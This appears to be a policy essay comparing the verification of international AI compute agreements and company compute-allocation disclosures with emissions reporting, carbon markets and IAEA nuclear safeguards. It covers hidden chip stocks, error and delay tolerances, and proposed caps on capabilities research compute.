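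Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute. Inspectors can watch known chips individually, even if a violation needs only a few, and in the worst case the operator can switch them off. New chips pass through a handful of factories. But a smaller hidden site uses less power, employs fewer people and looks more like an ordinary commercial building. They think sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents, a size that draws about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to conceal them. One classifier using satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

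They cannot rule out that a party actively concealing its chips has hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. At 40 per cent of top speed, even 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than ten months. They also guess that about a million chips would remain unexplained after further work to trace their owners. Epoch AI has so far traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Most of the unexplained million probably belong to buyers with nothing to hide, but a million H100s could complete about 30 such runs at once in 90 days.

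These figures come from public sources, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. The problem should also ease over time if governments track every new chip, because a hidden site could not replace or expand its hardware, and its old chips would fall behind. The risk would be greatest at the start of an agreement, when inspectors would have to trust a first declaration without earlier records to check it against. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if hidden sites can't be found, the system "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

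### The case for starting with cooperation

Some AI reporting schemes are worth adopting even if a hostile government could cheat them. The first schemes will probably be among companies and governments that want them to work, such as allies sharing information, regulators collecting figures from domestic companies, or rivals exchanging limited warnings because both fear being surprised. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal and, within political limits, one to share knowledge of AI risks. Participants in these first schemes would still make mistakes, use different definitions and leave things out, but cooperative review is good at fixing those problems.

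Hanle and colleagues report that climate reviews have materially improved the quality of countries' data, partly through the reviewers' recommendations and partly because experts take home what they learn from reviewing other countries. In 2019 they estimated that paying the experts needed for the Paris reviews would add only about $4 million a year. Similar reviews for AI could train people, settle how to count a training run, and show what ordinary records look like. Inspectors in any stricter system would need to know what ordinary records look like, because they can't recognise a suspicious gap until they know how large innocent gaps are.

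Governments may mistake a good review for proof that nothing is hidden. A reviewer who finds a country's declared data centres in order has learned nothing about undeclared ones, and a country that is cheating has good reason to keep its declared sites that way. Governments should therefore use a cooperative scheme for decisions that would still be sensible if one participant were lying, such as which safety problems to study together. The scheme should not be a government's reason for giving up a capability that it believes a rival might be building.

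Governments could also start with a lenient scheme and tighten it later, as China did with its carbon market, but this is usually harder under a treaty. China raised the fine for failing to hand over enough allowances from at most 30,000 yuan in 2021 to at least a million in August 2026, and it didn't need the consent of the companies that were cheating. Treaty members usually have to agree to new inspections, and a member that has begun to hide something will have a reason to refuse. Governments that want the option of stricter checks would do better to write the conditions for them into the first agreement, before anyone knows who will need to be inspected.

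## How much error and delay can each system tolerate?

Emissions reviewers can miss a few per cent of emissions and take years to notice without much harm. A count of AI chips that missed the same share could leave out enough hardware to train a frontier model, and the training could be over before the next report was due.

### The same 2 per cent

Suppose a country emits 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and its inventory leaves out 2 per cent. The missing 0.1 billion tonnes warm the planet by about 0.00005 °C. If the country repeated the omission every year for 20 years, the total warming from the missing emissions would be only about a thousandth of a degree.

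If a country had 5 million H100-equivalents and left 2 per cent of them off its declaration, 100,000 chips would be undeclared. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days and about 3 × 10^26 in 90 days. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world in September 2024, Colossus 1, had a capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The stock of 5 million is illustrative. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. The United States has far more. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there. Two per cent of China's stock would be about 40,000 chips, which would take 72 days to perform 10^26 operations.

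The table varies the two main assumptions and keeps the stock at 5 million. The last column shows the warming from omitting the same share of 5 billion tonnes.

| Share omitted | Hidden chips | Days to 10^26 FLOP at 20% of top speed | At 40% | At 50% | Warming from the same share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 1,157 | 579 | 463 | 0.000002 °C |
| 0.5% | 25,000 | 231 | 116 | 93 | 0.00001 °C |
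| 2% | 100,000 | 58 | 29 | 23 | 0.00005 °C |
| 5% | 250,000 | 23 | 12 | 9 | 0.0001 °C |

Slower chips delay the run but don't prevent it. Even at 20 per cent of top speed, a 2 per cent omission allows a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months. The omission has to fall to about 0.1 per cent before the run takes more than a year at every speed in the table. The Paris rules happen to let a country leave out the same share of its national emissions as insignificant.

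The times could also be roughly half as long if a developer trained entirely in 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise number format in which an H100 performs about twice the 10^15 operations a second assumed here. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines H100-equivalents by performance in that format.

It also matters who has the missing chips. A single government with all of them in one building could use them for one large run, but nobody could easily combine them if they belonged to thousands of universities and small firms that forgot to register a server. Emissions accountants don't need to make this distinction, but a verifier of AI needs to know the size of the largest cluster that could be missing, which can't be determined from a percentage error in the national total.

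### How accurate the counts are now

Published estimates of chip stocks have margins of error far wider than 2 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle figure is about a third of China's total.

Epoch AI's researchers used two methods to make the estimate. They added up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. They also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. Both estimates have wide ranges. For the first, the researchers considered it plausible that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling had been detected.

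One of the largest cases involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China.

Honest mistakes can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a category for other owners, which had inflated its world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. The correction was routine, like recalculating an emissions inventory. But an inspector could not use a count that might be off by a million chips to detect that 100,000 were missing.

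Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Governments may know more than they publish, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the American government secretly has a credible estimate. A treaty that gave inspectors serial numbers and factory records would greatly reduce the uncertainty, since current estimates depend on leaks, court papers and company accounts.

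### Years to notice, weeks to finish

Emissions reporting is slow even when everyone meets the deadlines. Consider gas that a factory releases in January 2023. The first transparency reports were due at the end of 2024 and could stop at 2022, so the gas may first appear in the report due at the end of 2026. The expert review can take another year. Nearly five years may therefore pass between the release and a published finding, or nearly six if a developing country uses its flexibility to submit figures that are three years old. (Industrialised countries submit inventories every year, which shortens the wait.)

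Reviewers cannot always set a deadline for corrections. Under UNFCCC guidance, when a developing country has used the flexibility it is allowed, they should not ask for an improvement "in the next submission", because the country itself estimates how long it will need.

The delay does little harm because warming depends on cumulative emissions. If a country leaves 0.1 billion tonnes a year out of its reports for five years, it can compensate by emitting 0.5 billion tonnes less over the next decade. The temperature afterwards will be roughly the same as if it had reported correctly and made the cuts on time. In the same five years, 100,000 hidden chips could complete twenty training runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, one after another.

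Chip counts also go out of date much faster than emissions data. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's stock triples every year, a two-year-old inventory will include only a ninth of its current capacity. At that rate, the stock grows by 2 per cent in about a week.

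Faster reporting could solve much of the delay problem. Manufacturers could report each delivery as it happens, while installing the chips and starting to run them can take weeks or months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. An inspector who received delivery records within days would have time to register most new chips before anyone could train on them.

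Smuggled chips are harder to register in time. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records, as an inventory reviewer might do for coal. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The comparison is useful evidence, but it appeared in September 2026, when the buyers could already have been using the chips for months or years.

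How quickly a verifier notices a hidden run also depends on where the run takes place. A power sensor like the one Kimpson tested might flag training within seconds in a declared data centre, but an undeclared one has no sensor, and investigators must first find the building.

### What inspectors can undo

If inspectors discover a hidden training run while it is under way, they can demand that the operator stop it and delete the unfinished model. Once the run is over, they can seal the chips, but staff may already have copied the model, and deleting one copy does not prove that no others exist.

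Much of the carbon dioxide from an unreported power station will also stay in the air for centuries after inspectors discover the station. But a country can offset those emissions with an equal cut elsewhere, whereas using fewer chips next year does not remove an AI model that already exists.

Other governments could still limit the damage by resuming their own training or trying to cut off the chips the violator needs to run its model for many users. The model would also lose value as others caught up. But these responses take time and cannot undo what the violator has already done with the model, such as stealing secrets or designing its successor. If an agreement is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing, inspectors have to detect the training run before it finishes.

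### Kilograms and deadlines

Nuclear inspectors already work to deadlines of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" and a "conversion time". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon.

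| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235.

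The IAEA's goal for each site has a quantity component and a timeliness component. To meet the first, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over the accounting period, even a little at a time. To meet the second, they must check often enough to conclude that nobody took a significant quantity all at once. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites the agency's rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. Inspectors therefore have days or weeks to notice missing plutonium metal, but may have most of a year for low-enriched uranium.

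Setting the goal in kilograms prevents large plants from hiding large losses behind small percentages. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The plant could meet a 1 per cent standard and still lose enough for several weapons. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes hiding a theft within measurement uncertainty and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. A chip owner could imitate the borrowing by moving servers ahead of the inspectors, though serial numbers and simultaneous visits would make that much harder.

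The same reasoning applies to AI chips. To detect a missing cluster of 32,000 chips, inspectors can tolerate an error of about 0.6 per cent in a stock of 5 million, but only 0.06 per cent in a stock of 50 million. Countries that keep adding chips will need increasingly accurate accounts.

Continuous monitoring shortens the time between checks. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the IAEA's network of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. The treaty could use similar monitoring around data centres, and would require chip operators to declare their workloads. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments should track AI chips about as seriously as nuclear material, and should concentrate them so that inspectors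 have fewer sites to watch.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA a vital role model because it uncovered undeclared nuclear work in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. Those were successes, but detection did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a nuclear device. The IAEA had found the discrepancies in the 1990s, so other governments had about a decade to respond, whereas they might have weeks after discovering a hidden training run.

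### A quantity that keeps shrinking

An AI agency could define its own significant quantity as the number of chips that could complete a dangerous training run, and its own conversion time as the days they would need:

days needed = F ÷ (N × r × u × 86,400)

F is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of hidden chips, r is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and u is the fraction of that speed each chip achieves. There are 86,400 seconds in a day. The table starts with a run of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent of top speed. Later entries are based on the assumption that better training methods cut the operations needed for the same capability to a sixth each year.

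| Hidden H100s | Days needed now | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 289 | 48 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 2,894 | 482 | 80 |

An agency that takes up to six months to find a hidden site of 10,000 chips would be in time today but far too late next year. Even if methods improve only threefold a year, the site would need 96 days for an equivalent training run after one year and 32 days after two, still too fast for the agency to catch. Smaller runs may benefit less from new methods, but the computation they need would still fall at any plausible rate of progress.

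The IAEA can keep using instruments and inspection schedules designed around eight kilograms of plutonium because that amount will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now. Governments could define a similar quantity for AI, but they would have to agree on which capability is dangerous and then revise the quantity every year or so, using evidence that mostly belongs to the developers.

A treaty could avoid annual negotiations by cutting the quantity automatically, for instance by a factor of six a year unless its members agreed otherwise. Inspectors would eventually have to account for individual servers, as they would under the very low limits in MIRI's draft.

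### Which nuclear tools could transfer

Parts of the IAEA's system could be useful even without a fixed quantity. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses how feasible an AI version of each of 24 IAEA tools would be, considering its technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political interest and how soon it could be introduced. Krawec describes three of them in detail.

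An open-source database is highly feasible. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, government publications, scientific articles and social media posts about nuclear activity, and updates twice a day. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day removing irrelevant items and correcting the labels. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI development, covering new models, patents and chip shipments, without permission from any government or company.

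Voluntary reporting is moderately feasible. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, and can report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. AI developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add summaries of their compute use. This depends on developers remaining willing to report.

An itemised hardware inventory is not very feasible for now because no central authority exists to demand one. Data-centre operators would have to give such an authority a confidential list of their chips, servers, networking and cooling equipment, much as nuclear plants list their material.

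These ratings describe how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much cheating it would reveal. A public database would be much more current than an emissions inventory, but a government hiding 100,000 chips would try to keep them out of the news. The hardware inventory would be more useful against that government, because inspectors could compare it with factory records and the chips they found on site. The main obstacle to the inventory is institutional, and governments could remove that obstacle by creating an agency. Krawec also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing open sources, declarations and inspection results, since one may reveal an error in another.

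### How tight the deadline is

Besides chips, a developer needs skilled staff, data and experiments to train a frontier model, and some of its runs may fail. If the experiments and failed runs used four times as much compute as the final run, 100,000 hidden chips would need nearly five months for all the work, instead of 29 days for the final run alone. A government without an established AI industry might need years.

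The IAEA deals with a similar uncertainty by assuming the worst. Its conversion times assume that the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested its processes and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. For AI, the equivalent assumption is that a developer does its experiments openly on declared chips and hides only the final run. This assumption is reasonable for a country with leading AI companies but probably too pessimistic for most others. An AI agency could set different detection deadlines for different countries. The IAEA already accepts longer detection times where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

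The deadline also depends on how much a short lead matters. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and this has not stopped Chinese developers from competing. If leads of that size remain manageable, a verifier could discover a finished training run some months late and still leave rivals time to catch up. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice before a government leaves. Finke proposes four months for an AI agreement, partly because an outsider might build a frontier data centre in that time.

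A seven-month lead may become more valuable as AI speeds up AI research, so governments should be cautious about relying on past experience. But even if they could safely wait a year to learn of a violation, the five-year cycle of emissions reporting and review would be much too slow.

Emissions reporting can tolerate less error when money or a legal target depends on it. At an illustrative price of $50 a tonne, an omission of 0.1 billion tonnes is worth $5 billion. Suppose a country has promised to cut its emissions by 20 per cent, from 5 billion tonnes to 4 billion, but reaches only 4.05 billion. If it leaves out 2 per cent of its emissions in the target year alone, it reports 3.97 billion tonnes and appears to have kept its promise. If it also leaves out 2 per cent in the starting year, it reports a fall from 4.9 billion tonnes to 3.97 billion, which matches the true fall of 19 per cent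 and misses the target.

Carbon markets therefore check emissions more often than the Paris Agreement does. China's market, for example, requires power companies to keep monthly coal samples. But even when a shortfall is discovered late, a regulator can still make a company surrender the missing allowances, and a country that missed its target can still make further cuts.

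## What happens when AI companies report compute as firms report emissions?

Carbon markets are also the nearest precedent for the compute reporting that AI companies began in autumn 2026. In September Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute. In November the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed that all the leading developers publish such figures regularly and let an outside auditor check them. An AI company would then account for its chips much as a power station in a carbon market accounts for its coal.

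### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures appeared days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic measured how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. One reason for including compute is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

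From 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For research done by AI, the share was about 12 per cent. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because it did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, and it left out the compute for safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. It also notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute is a poor measure of effort.

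These choices affect the result a great deal. Suppose a tenth of the research compute went to projects that improve both safety and capabilities. Anthropic's rule doesn't count those projects as safety research, so the safety share stays at 6 per cent. Counting them would raise it to 16 per cent. The choice of week also matters. If safety research uses 5 units of compute a week and other research uses 45, the safety share is 10 per cent. In a week when a large training run adds another 45 units, the share falls to about 5 per cent, even though safety research still uses 5 units. Carbon markets mostly avoid this problem because companies report whole years.

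Outsiders can check a company's total compute better than how that total is split. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its researchers estimate the compute that five frontier developers use, including rented chips. Outsiders can also compare a reported total with spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an illustrative $2 per H100-hour, that would buy 5 billion hours, enough to run about 2.3 million H100s all quarter. If a company with that budget reported only a million H100s, it would have to explain the difference, as a country does when its fuel supply doesn't match its reported fuel use.

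Neither method shows what share of the compute went to safety. A current sensor like Kimpson's can flag training at a site that has declared none, but safety researchers also train models. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic's figure of 6 per cent. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes and accepts that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, though redactions may limit what the evaluators can publish, as happened with METR.

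### How a power station reports

Governments settled many of these questions for carbon markets long ago. In early 2025 they operated 80 carbon taxes and markets covering about 28 per cent of global emissions, according to *Insights on Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification in Carbon Pricing* (Dünnenberger, Astrera and colleagues, 2026). Emitters typically measure their own emissions, but the law defines who must report, how they must measure, what a verifier must check and what happens to those who don't comply.

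In the EU's carbon market, the operator of a power station writes a monitoring plan listing its fuels, meters, laboratory tests and calculation methods, which a regulator has to approve. The operator then measures the fuel it burns all year, and a large station generally has to know the quantity to within 1.5 per cent. It multiplies the quantity by an emission factor, as a national compiler does, and reports the result the following spring.

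Before submitting the report, the operator hires an accredited verifier, who compares the figures with the plan, the meters and the fuel invoices. At a station emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year, the verifier treats an error of 2 per cent as material, meaning large enough to block approval, while the limit at smaller sites is 5 per cent. The operator then surrenders one allowance for each tonne. An operator that surrenders too few pays a fine of 100 euros per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and still owes the allowances. For the station in the earlier examples, which emits 2.4 million tonnes a year, a shortfall of 1 per cent would cost at least 2.4 million euros in fines.

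### The same routine for chips

The AI Futures Project calls its version of compute reporting verified compute allocation disclosure. Lifland (2026) defines it in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* as records that classify how a company uses its compute and are verified by third-party auditors. The auditors must establish that the company used the compute they can see as it claims, and that it has no compute they cannot see.

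Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn this into four steps:

1. The company logs every workload, with its chip-hours, the type of chip and details that depend on the kind of work. For a research job these include who owns it and what code and data it uses.
2. The company converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and adds them up. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. The company also estimates how much of its compute stood idle.
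3. The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 research projects that it classified as not advancing capabilities.
4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The table shows their example of a disclosure and how it might change if the company moved compute away from capabilities research. All figures are percentages of the company's total compute.

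| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 11 |
| Other research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Customer use that feeds back into training counts towards capabilities, so the capabilities total falls from 66 to 20 per cent. In the first column, other research accounts for 4 of the 68 points of research compute, or about 6 per cent, which is close to the share Anthropic reported for safety.

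The purpose is to slow AI development. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors, by a year. They do not think a year is enough, and want governments to use that time to prepare something more durable.

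### What carries over from carbon markets

Much of the carbon-market procedure would work for chips. Dünnenberger and colleagues stress that a reported tonne should mean the same thing for every emitter and over time, and a published ratio for converting between chip types would make chip-hours similarly consistent. Suppose a company runs its research on 100,000 new chips and serves customers with 400,000 H100s. Research takes 38 per cent of the compute if each new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and 50 per cent if it counts as four. Either ratio might be defensible, depending on the number format and the type of work, but the company shouldn't be able to switch between them when it nears a limit. Carbon markets fix such methods in advance through the monitoring plan.

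Compute reporting can also borrow liability for false statements from emissions reporting, although existing law provides little of it. Dean and Larsen would first place the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers. As passed in 2025, that law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic recently spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 minutes. They therefore want to move the disclosure as soon as possible into financial reports, where false statements can have serious legal consequences, or into a regulation with comparable force. They expect that a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure will want staff to check it first.

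The AI auditing profession hardly exists yet. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objects that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund independent assessors. Funding is already an issue. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 worth of AI tokens, using credits OpenAI paid for.

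Like AI companies, power stations in the EU choose and pay their verifiers, but a national accreditation body supervises those verifiers and can end their right to practise. Some verifiers would fail even with more supervision, as did the two in China that ignored fake coal tests. Dünnenberger and colleagues recommend that governments also keep enough expert staff to recheck the data themselves. According to Stan, California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. A cap that began in January 2027 would run without them for at least a year.

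Public disclosure is harder to copy from emissions reporting. Dünnenberger and colleagues want governments to publish the data for every installation unless there is a clear case for confidentiality. If an AI company published its figures every fortnight, a rival could tell from them when a large training run began and ended, because the share of compute used for capabilities research would jump. Lifland's proposal treats public disclosure as desirable but not essential, so a company could give the detailed figures to auditors or a regulator and publish broader averages.

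### Every chip-hour correct, the cap exceeded

Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, which provide 336 million H100-hours over two weeks, and can use at most 15 per cent of those hours, or 50.4 million, for capabilities research. One research project uses 16.8 million, or 5 per cent of the total, to train a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. This could make the model safer, because it would be less likely to act on an error, and more capable, because it could complete longer tasks. The table shows the company's disclosure under each classification of the project, in millions of H100-hours.

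| Use | Project counted as capabilities | Project counted as other research |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 174.7 (52%) | 174.7 (52%) |
| Capabilities research | 60.5 (18%) | 43.7 (13%) |
| Other research | 40.3 (12%) | 57.1 (17%) |
| Safeguard classifiers | 37.0 (11%) | 37.0 (11%) |
| Idle | 23.5 (7%) | 23.5 (7%) |
| Total | 336.0 | 336.0 |

The company exceeds the cap by a fifth in the first case and stays well below it in the second, but its logs are the same in both. An auditor could confirm every chip-hour and still not know whether the company had complied.

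Coal releases the same carbon dioxide whatever the operator's reason for burning it, so weighing fuel involves no such decision. To report emissions 5 per cent below the true figure, the power station would have to misstate how much coal it burned or how much carbon the coal contained, and an invoice or a laboratory sample could expose the lie.

Emissions reporting also has classification problems. The EU's market counts the carbon dioxide from burning wood as zero if the wood meets sustainability rules, so a power station that weighs its wood correctly can still report the wrong emissions if it misclassifies the wood. But those rules mostly concern where the wood came from and how it was harvested, and certifiers can check documents on both. Whether a research project advances capabilities depends on what its results will make possible, which the researchers may not know when they start.

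Dean and Larsen try to limit disputes by counting any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, the project in the example belongs in the first column. But much safety research teaches something about how models work, so the company could still claim that the effect on capabilities was too small to count. Dean and Larsen concede that a precise definition is hard to give, and think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute to advance capabilities substantially.

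Westover and Sheffield set three tests for a definition of restricted activities. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still work if companies adjust or relabel their projects, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. If experts disagree too often, Westover and Sheffield would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. That would make auditing easier, but safety researchers would then compete with capabilities researchers for the same 15 per cent.

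The sample of 30 projects, which Dean and Larsen would draw in proportion to compute, would help to expose doubtful cases. In the second column of the table, the doubtful project accounts for 5 of the 17 points of other research, so the chance that 30 independent draws all miss it is (12/17)^30, or less than 1 in 10,000. Readers of the disclosure would almost certainly learn that the project existed, but they would have to judge it from the company's own description.

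AI could do much of the sorting, and Anthropic already uses Claude for a related task, measuring how much of the company's research AI performs. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation, IT之家 reports. Anthropic found that Claude led about 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Automated grading makes it practical to classify thousands of projects every two weeks, but an auditor would have to test the grader before relying on it, because the company being audited built it.

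### What a 6 per cent error would allow

Dean and Larsen call their basic method "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under heavy pressure to distort their reports. Misclassification is one of their main worries, since it can happen without anyone explicitly lying. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or staff might conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

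They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under that pressure. The estimate comes from reasoning about how well the measures would work, not from a trial in which auditors checked a company's disclosure against the true figure. The blog version says they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any given detail. The 6 per cent is best treated as a design target until somebody tests it.

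An error of 6 per cent of total compute would be large beside a cap of 15 per cent, because a company that reported 15 could really be using 21. By the standards of the EU's carbon market, a verifier would reject the report. But the effect on the pace of research would be smaller than that comparison suggests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

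software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a company cuts research compute from 66 to 15 per cent of its total and labour stays the same, progress slows to (15/66)^0.45, or 51 per cent of its former pace. If the true figure is 21 per cent, progress slows to 60 per cent. The company has broken the rule by a wide margin, but most of the slowdown still happens. AI agents also do some of the research labour and need compute to run, so a cap that included them would slow progress more.

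Tadepalli uses the model to question METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration at Anthropic. When researchers become more productive, companies have good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and allowing for this brings AI's share below half. If research compute matters that much, limiting it is a sensible way to slow progress.

A percentage cap also lets the capped compute grow with the company's total, even if reporting is exact. If a company's total compute triples every year, as the world's stock did in 2025, 15 per cent of the new total will exceed 66 per cent of the original total after about 16 months. Intensity targets in climate policy have the same problem, because they limit emissions per unit of output and so let total emissions rise as the economy grows. A government could cap chip-hours instead of shares, or lower the percentage over time,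 but auditors would then need to know the company's total compute as accurately as the split.

### Whether to begin with imperfect reports

Some critics of compute limits also want to slow AI down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, agrees that limits on inputs are easy to measure and agree to, but finds them "fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that developers must meet before continuing, and with limits on how much progress they may make at a time. He also warns that a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. A two-week reporting cycle would address part of that concern, though a classification dispute could easily last longer.

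Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, prefers stopping companies from using their newest models internally. This targets the research that AI does for its developers, without requiring anyone to judge whether each project advances capabilities. Replying on LessWrong in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland (Lifland) and romeo (2026) rate compute caps as similarly good or slightly better. They think a cap would slow research sooner, while delaying the use of new models would bring more lasting benefits, so ideally they would do both.

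Restricting internal use would not remove the need for compute records. Lifland points out that auditors would still have to establish that none of the company's internal workloads ran a restricted model, and that they had not missed any of its compute. The same applies to a rule requiring approval before large training runs. Logging compute and searching for missing chips would therefore be useful under most of the alternatives, even if governments decided the line between capabilities and safety was too uncertain to enforce.

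Carbon markets also offer a practical reason to start with reporting alone. Dünnenberger and colleagues advise governments to require emissions reports for two or three years before pricing emissions, because regulators need good data to decide how many allowances to issue. The proposed AI cap would begin about six weeks after the proposal's publication. Larsen and Dean have a reason to hurry because they expect AI progress to accelerate soon, but a cap based on a few weeks of data could easily be too loose, as the EU's first carbon cap was.

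Companies could start reporting voluntarily before the cap is settled. The reports would let a company that slowed down prove it to its competitors, and Larsen and Dean hope that growing evidence of danger would then lead others to slow down too. They also argue that governments could write a workable law faster if companies had already built and tested the reporting system. Companies have less reason to relabel a project while no limit depends on the label. An auditor who later suspects a company of moving work out of the capabilities category could check how it classified similar projects before the cap.
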